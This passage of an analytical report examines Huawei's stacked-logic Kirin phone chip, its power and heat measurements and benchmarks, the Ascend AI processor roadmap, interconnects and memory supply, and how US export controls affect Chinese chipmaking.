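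Equal density would not mean equal performance. Stacking older layers does not make their transistors switch faster or use less energy per switch at the same voltage. The headline of a May report by Caixin Global (2026) misdescribed Huawei's density target as a performance target. According to the same report, TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips by 2028, three years before Huawei's target date. TSMC would reach that density with a single layer, and its customers could stack two layers to increase it further.

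雷峰网 noted that at its October briefing on the new phone chip, Huawei did not give an equivalent process node for the density it has already achieved. That was wise, because 238 million transistors over two layers don't correspond to any single process.

### What did Huawei measure in its heat paper?

Stacking puts more circuits under each square millimetre, and heat from the lower tier has to escape through the upper silicon. Hutcheson at TechInsights was among those who raised this concern after He Tingbo's keynote. He Tingbo answered on 4 September with measurements from the Kirin 2026. She argues that most of a phone chip's energy goes into moving data along wires, so a chip with shorter wires produces less heat.

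Huawei lowered the voltage and clock speed of each block until it did the same work as the corresponding block in the Kirin 9030 Pro. The processor figures in the table include the voltages from a test at 25°C in He Tingbo's July paper. The digital signal processor (DSP) handles tasks such as processing radio signals, and the neural processing unit (NPU) runs AI models.

| Block | Equal work | Voltage | Clock speed | Power | Power per mm² of footprint |
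| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPU | 29 trillion operations per second | 0.85 → 0.55 V | −63% | −66% | −73% |
| Graphics (GPU) | 61 frames per second | about 0.2 V lower | not reported | −58% | not reported |
| Processor (CPU) performance core | Same performance | 1.1 → 0.9 V | −9% | −41% | −5.6% |
| DSP | Same task | not reported | not reported | −25% | +24% |

The NPU does save energy, but shorter wires explain less of the saving than the paper's argument suggests. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so the lower voltage alone cuts it by 58%. Ignoring leakage, the NPU must also charge about 19% less capacitance per operation to reach 66%, and shorter wires can explain at most that 19% reduction.

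The NPU could run at such a low voltage because it spread the work over more cores, each of which could run slowly. Its power density fell by more than its power, so its footprint must have grown by about a quarter. Huawei compared two different NPUs, not flat and folded versions of the same one. Engineers could also have run more cores slowly at low voltage on a flat chip if it had enough space. LogicFolding mainly helped by providing that space without enlarging the chip.

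The processor core is a better test, because extra cores don't speed up a task that has to run in sequence. Its lower voltage and clock speed should together cut power by 39%, which leaves only about 3% to be explained by lower capacitance. The voltages are rounded, so that 3% is uncertain. Shorter wires probably also contributed to the lower voltage, because if signals arrive early, engineers can lower the voltage until the gates use up the spare time.

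### Does stacked logic overheat?

The results disprove the simplest form of the objection, that a denser chip must give off more heat for the same work. But an equal-work test cannot show how hot the chip gets at full load. At full speed, the new NPU performs 70 trillion operations per second, 141% more than the old one, at a clock speed about 11% lower. If it needed the old one's 0.85 volts, it would use nearly twice as much power, and its power density would be about 55% higher. It probably needs less voltage than that.

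Folding concentrated the DSP's heat, because it cut the block's power by a quarter but its area by 40%. He Tingbo reports that Huawei redesigned the block for the Kirin 2027, where it uses 47% less power than the flat version and has a lower power density.

To limit heat, Huawei's engineers avoided folding power-hungry circuits, kept hot blocks apart and put the hottest where heat could escape most easily, according to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026). He Tingbo concedes that heat from the lower tier must still pass through the upper one, and calls the Kirin 2026 a conservative design. Heat may have been one reason for that caution.

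Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed*, wrote that the folded chip runs cooler than its predecessor, but the published figures don't establish this. ChinaXiv's summary of the paper mentions temperature measurements, but Zhou and the Chinese press reported only voltages, clock speeds and power. To check the claim, a tester would need the temperature at the hottest point of each tier after a long period at full load.

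### How much logic did Huawei fold?

Descriptions of the two dies differ. IT之家 reports that one die holds computing logic and the other holds memory. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also questions how much logic Huawei stacks, since the lower die is mostly cache and input and output circuits. By this description, the chip resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, which has been on the market for years.

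Bùi's account of the teardown reconciles these descriptions with Huawei's. Each large block, including the NPU, the graphics processor and the modem, spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the calculation units are on the upper die. The core's two closest caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. Xu Songyu gave the same example in October, saying that the path between a core and these caches often limits the core's clock speed.

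This division is finer than V-Cache's, but easier than the gate-by-gate folding He Tingbo wants for later chips. Memory blocks come ready-made, so engineers can assign them to the lower tier by hand before the software places any gates. Her requirements for a "τ-native" toolchain therefore apply more to future chips than to this one.

Downing's article also covers a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm, which designs competing phone chips, will license the patents behind LogicFolding. If the report is correct, Qualcomm sees some value in the technique, or at least in avoiding a dispute over it.

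### What did independent testers find?

Geekerwan's results support Huawei's claim about power. According to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), the new processor used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro at the same clock speed. Huawei's 41% reduction partly reflects a 9% lower clock speed. Without that difference, the reduction would be about 35%, close to Geekerwan's result. Geekerwan also found that the chip ran games about as smoothly as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite while using much less power.

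Raw speed is less impressive. The table shows Geekerwan's scores in Geekbench 7, a common processor test.

| Chip | Year | Single core | All cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| **Kirin 9050 Pro** | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
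| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

In Geekbench 7, the Kirin gained 14% on a single core and 20% on all cores. The single-core gain is close to the 12.7% rise in clock speed, which suggests that each core does about as much per clock cycle as before. But Geekbench 7 did not yet support Huawei's operating system properly, and the phone limited its clock speed during the test. 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10 to 15% higher than measured.

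Even with 15% added, the single-core score would be about 2,085, well below that of Apple's 2023 chip. Bernstein analysts cited by IT之家 think Huawei's chip has narrowed Apple's lead from about four years to three. The scores support that estimate for work spread across all cores, but the gap is wider for a single core.

TechInsights has confirmed that the Kirin 9030 generation uses the N+3 process, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* examines how SMIC makes the chips. The physical evidence for the folded chip comes mainly from Geekerwan and Kurnal, whose work shows that Huawei is mass-producing a chip with two bonded dies. Only Huawei is in a position to compare the folded chip's performance with that of a flat version of the same design.

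### What counts as one of the 381 chips?

In May, He Tingbo attributed 381 chips over six years to the Tau law. SoyaCincau (2026) described the chips more loosely, as based on related concepts. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's site wrongly described all 381 as having vertically stacked circuits.

Yu Chengdong, who heads Huawei's consumer business, also gave the total as 381 in October. He called the products "τ chips" and said they were for phones, AI, general computing, networks and cars, according to IT之家's *余承东：华为半导体已在手机、AI、智能汽车等领域成功设计并量产381款τ芯片* (2026). The total had not changed since May, although the Kirin 9050 Pro, the only folded processor, was on sale by October. Either Yu used an old figure, or the 381 do not include that processor.

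He Tingbo has also called the Kirin 2026 the first complete "τ chip", which implies that the other 381 are incomplete. Huawei has not published a list of these chips or its criteria for counting them.

The number is better evidence of Huawei's design work than of its Tau scaling law. It comes to more than 60 chips a year, all since the American rules of 2020. Many were probably small or variants of earlier designs, but Huawei needed working software for every one.

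### Which design tools made the Kirin?

Huawei says the chip has no American components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). Even if that is true, it doesn't show which design tools Huawei used, because the company could say the same of a chip its engineers had laid out with an old copy of Cadence's Innovus. Amir notes that Huawei had already declared its phones free of American parts in 2019, when its designers had only just lost access to American software updates.

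At Huawei's October briefing, Xu Songyu said that the team had no model to follow and had to work out tools and methods with its partners, according to 新浪数码's *当逻辑折叠重构SoC* (2026). 雷峰网 reported that tools, flows and methods were all missing when the work began. Neither report names a program, so both could equally describe a new Chinese router or new scripts around an American one.

The most direct evidence is Diao Yanqiu's September list of the Chinese tools in "τ EDA V0.1". Huawei used those tools on a LogicFolding project that was very probably the Kirin 2026, so the list links Chinese tools to a chip that people can buy. Nobody made such a link in the accounts of the November forum. But 紫牛新闻 did not report whether Huawei used Chinese tools for every step, or whether its engineers checked the results with foreign tools.

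He Tingbo had measurements from finished silicon by 25 May 2026. First chips usually take at least eight weeks to come back from the factory, so Huawei must have sent the design there by March, and probably earlier. If the chain that Phlexing announced in November is newer than "τ EDA V0.1", the Kirin is not proof that the newer chain works.

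## What could the toolchain change for Huawei's AI processors?

Tau EDA will probably not increase how many Ascend AI processors Huawei can make in 2026 or 2027. Memory supply limits that number, and Huawei's engineers have very likely finished designing those chips already. Better design software could matter more from 2028, especially for the Ascend 990, which Huawei plans to build with LogicFolding around 2030.

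### The Ascend line in late 2026

Huawei's current AI processor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same computing dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the user's text. The model can process many words at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. The 950DT is for training and for decoding, the stage in which the model writes its answer piece by piece. Decoding needs faster memory because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each piece.

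Both versions perform about 1 petaflops (a thousand trillion operations per second) in FP8, an 8-bit number format. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, that is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

| Chip | Date | Peak speed, FP8 | Memory | LogicFolding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 petaflops | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | No |
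| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 petaflops | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | No |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | About 2 petaflops | – | No |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | About 4 petaflops | 14.4 TB/s | No |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | – | – | No |
| Ascend 990 | Around 2030 | – | – | Yes |

In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two chips and moved the training version forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). According to TrendForce, the July version of the Tau paper names the 990 as the first AI chip with folded logic. Nvidia may have such a chip earlier, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to stack logic in 2028.

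Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into systems it calls SuperPoDs. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have more than 1,000 SuperPoDs built with the older 910C. In 2025 Huawei announced two larger models, the Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 processors and the Atlas 960 with up to 15,488. At full size, an Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets and takes up about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Its peak speed on 4-bit numbers would be about 17 times that of an Nvidia rack with 72 B300 processors, but it needs 114 times as many chips.

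It is unclear whether any customer has a full-size Atlas 950. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reports that the model is in commercial use, but says the previous maximum was 1,024 processors. The demonstration system in ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) also had 1,024, the size of one building block of the full cluster.

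The newest model, the Atlas 960E, links up to 4,096 processors. Huawei (2026) gives its peak speed as 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in FP8, the same as the planned total for the Atlas 950, which uses twice as many chips. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) still lists 15,488 chips for the 960 generation, so Huawei may also be planning a larger version.

### UnifiedBus and shared memory

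At the system level of the Tau law, engineers try to shorten the time processors spend waiting for each other's data. He Tingbo writes that moving data takes more than 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster.

Computers traditionally move data in two ways. Inside one machine, a processor reads memory over a bus by giving an address, and the hardware fetches the data. Between machines, software packs the data into messages, sends them over a network and unpacks them at the other end. *a story of unified bus* (2025), a memoir by an engineer who worked on the early protocol, describes this split as the problem Huawei set out to solve. UnifiedBus gives all the memory in a cluster a common set of addresses, so one processor can read another's memory almost as if it were its own.

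In the May paper, He Tingbo reports that this cut the time for remote memory access from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds, a 500-fold reduction. She calls the result measured but doesn't give the distance or the number of switches. Light travels about 20 metres through glass fibre in 100 nanoseconds, so the memory could be at most 10 metres from the processor to allow a round trip in that time, even if the switches and memory added no delay. The figure therefore cannot apply to memory access between opposite ends of a full Atlas 950.

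Other figures from Huawei are more plausible for a whole cluster. Xu Zhijun gave a latency of 2.1 microseconds in 2025, according to World Energy. ChinaTechNews reports 200 nanoseconds between neighbouring points in the network and about 3 microseconds overall. If the old system took 50 microseconds, as the 500-fold claim implies, 3 microseconds would be a 17-fold improvement.

Latency matters most for small messages. At 1 terabyte per second, a 10-kilobyte message takes 10 nanoseconds to send, so a latency of 3 microseconds accounts for nearly all of the delay. A 1-gigabyte transfer takes a millisecond, so the same latency hardly matters. Many current AI models contain many specialised subnetworks and send each piece of text to a few of them. These subnetworks can run on different processors, which produces many small messages and suits Huawei's design.

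Connections between processors can differ in speed even when the processors share common addresses. In Nvidia's 72-processor racks, all the chips can send at full speed at the same time. In the large SuperPoDs, distant processors share some of the links, so programmers still have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring processors. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of a cluster to the other.

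Shared memory also makes brief faults more serious, because a processor waiting on a remote memory address may fail if the response doesn't arrive. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Liao (2025) reported 3.9 brief optical-link interruptions a day in a 512-processor cluster. If interruptions increase in proportion to cluster size, an 8,192-processor cluster would have about 62 a day. Huawei's remedy is to resend lost data over a backup link, which it says makes the links 100 times more reliable.

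### Hi-ONE and the hundredfold forecast

Copper cables cannot carry several terabits per second from each processor across a room. Huawei therefore developed Hi-ONE, an optical unit that sits about 5 centimetres from the processor and converts its electrical signals to light. In conventional designs, the electrical signals travel about a metre before conversion. Hi-ONE links reach up to 100 metres.

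Huawei says 5,500 Hi-ONE units in the Atlas 960E replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per processor. The capacities are consistent, since 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits per second carry slightly more data than 48,000 modules at 0.8 terabits per second.

He Tingbo wants to stack more of the system vertically after 2030. Today an AI processor gets its data and power through the edges of its die. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the edge, so each computing unit gets half as much data. She proposes putting memory and voltage regulators above or below the logic, where the number of connections grows with the area. This is her main reason for expecting "hardware integration" in AI systems to grow more than 100-fold by 2035.

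| Claim | Type of evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote access in about 100 ns | Measured, according to He Tingbo | Distance and test conditions |
| 7.2 terabits per second per Hi-ONE unit | Product specification; her May paper gave 8 | Independent test |
| 550 kW saved in the Atlas 960E | Comparison with conventional modules | Details of the comparison |
| 8 exaflops in the Atlas 960E | Peak speed | Speed on real AI models |
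| Up to 10-fold yearly improvement for AI | Forecast | Which delay should shrink |
| More than 100-fold integration by 2035 | Forecast | A definition of integration |

In the July revision, He Tingbo presents the tenfold yearly rate as an expectation for the next decade and limits it to the generation of AI output, according to 芯东西's *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (2026). She no longer bases the rate on production experience.

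### What limits Huawei's output?

The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it, and export controls restrict its sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Processor | Estimated units, 2026 | Probable memory |
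| --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles and smuggling |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, or 3.8% of the 23 million that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia. That comparison uses peak speeds, and the real gap is probably wider because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

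The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high, and without those 240,000 processors Huawei's output would be about 14% lower. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) reports that both versions of the 950 use HBM of Huawei's own design, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to the kind used in phones.

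Wafer production is the next constraint. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times, which slows production and adds chances for error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process is half as dense as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser than N+3.

Yield limits how large Huawei can make each die. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, and 35% of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). Real yields are probably higher, because designers can switch off faulty cores, but the calculation still explains why Huawei made the dies smaller. Low yield also makes an Ascend difficult to fold. If Huawei bonded two untested wafers with 400-square-millimetre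 dies, only 12% of the pairs would have two working dies.

### A five-layer memory at ISSCC 2027

Huawei is also working on the memory shortage itself. The draft programme of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), published on 23 November, lists a Huawei paper on custom HBM for 16 February 2027. According to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026), the paper's title describes a design that includes five bonded wafers, built-in memory controllers, 64 channels and 4,096 data connections.

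That is twice as many connections as in HBM4, the newest standard. Bandwidth is the number of connections times the speed of each, so Huawei could match an HBM4 stack with connections that run half as fast. At the same conference, Samsung will present a memory that runs at 17 gigabits per second per connection. If it has the 2,048 connections of HBM4, it transfers about 4.4 terabytes per second, and Huawei's memory would need 8.5 gigabits per second per connection to match it. Huawei has not yet disclosed the speed of its connections.

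Bonding whole wafers makes yield a problem here too. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks will have five working dies, unless spare circuits can repair some of the faulty ones. Capacity could be another weakness, since standard HBM stacks often have 8 or 12 layers of memory.

李 (2026) reports in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* that ISSCC accepts only designs that their makers have built and measured. Huawei must therefore have working samples, but it may not be able to mass-produce them. 王 (2026) writes in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* that it is unclear whether this memory is connected to the Ascend line.

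### Where better design software would help

Huawei cannot make a new processor without working design software, but better software wouldn't increase its supply of memory. If new tools had made every Ascend 10% faster, the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output would have risen from 3.8% to 4.2% of Nvidia's. A delay would have a larger effect, because Huawei plans to double performance with each generation. If faulty tools held up a new chip for a year, Huawei would have to spend that year selling processors with half the new chip's performance.

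The quality of the chips will matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Most of that lead comes from denser transistors and larger packages, which design software cannot replace. But Huawei will have to get as much as it can out of SMIC's processes, and good placement, routing and timing tools help with that.

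Power delivery is the clearest use for Phlexing's tools. A processor that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes. At that current, 0.1 milliohms of resistance in the supply would turn 100 watts into heat. If the power arrived at 1.4 volts and a regulator on the chip halved the voltage, the same resistance would waste 25 watts. Another of Huawei's ISSCC papers describes a stacked regulator for AI processors that handles 33 amperes and helps cut system power by 59 watts. A 1,000-ampere processor would need about 30 such regulators, and engineers would have to check how they interact when thousands of computing units start at once.

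The Ascend 990 needs more than that, because designers must also divide large blocks between tiers. If designing it and bringing it into production takes two years, they need the tools by 2028, well before mid-2030, the earliest date ICwise estimates. Huawei may therefore have to design its first folded Ascend with internal tools and a lot of manual work, as it did with the Kirin.

### Do American controls still hold Huawei back?

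He Tingbo argues that a company no longer needs the most advanced lithography to compete. Her evidence is the folded phone chip and the SuperPoDs, which Huawei developed after losing access to leading factories. Market forecasts also suggest that the export controls have helped Chinese suppliers. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance are speeding up Nvidia's retreat. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of that market.

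Epoch AI disagrees, arguing that controls have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive". It points to the shortage of HBM and to SMIC's outdated processes. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. It also reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

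The two sides are partly measuring different things. Controls can create a market for Huawei and still slow down Chinese AI. Suppose Chinese companies get 1 million units of computing power from domestic chips and another million from Nvidia. If controls then remove Nvidia while domestic supply grows to 1.2 million, the domestic share rises from 50% to 100%, but Chinese companies have 40% less computing power.

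Neither side has much evidence about the effect of design software. Market shares reflect limits on the sale of finished chips, and Epoch AI's production estimates mainly reflect limits on memory and factory equipment. Epoch AI does list design tools among the unsolved problems for Huawei's 2031 density target. The controls on these tools have clearly created years of work for Huawei, but no one has published an estimate of how many more Ascends it would have made with American tools, or how much better they would have been.

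Controls on chips may also make the controls on design software less effective over time. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they could not import. Those who lose this access have more reason to buy Ascends, although Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet demand. Extra revenue could pay for more chip designs, which would give Chinese toolmakers more large projects to learn from.
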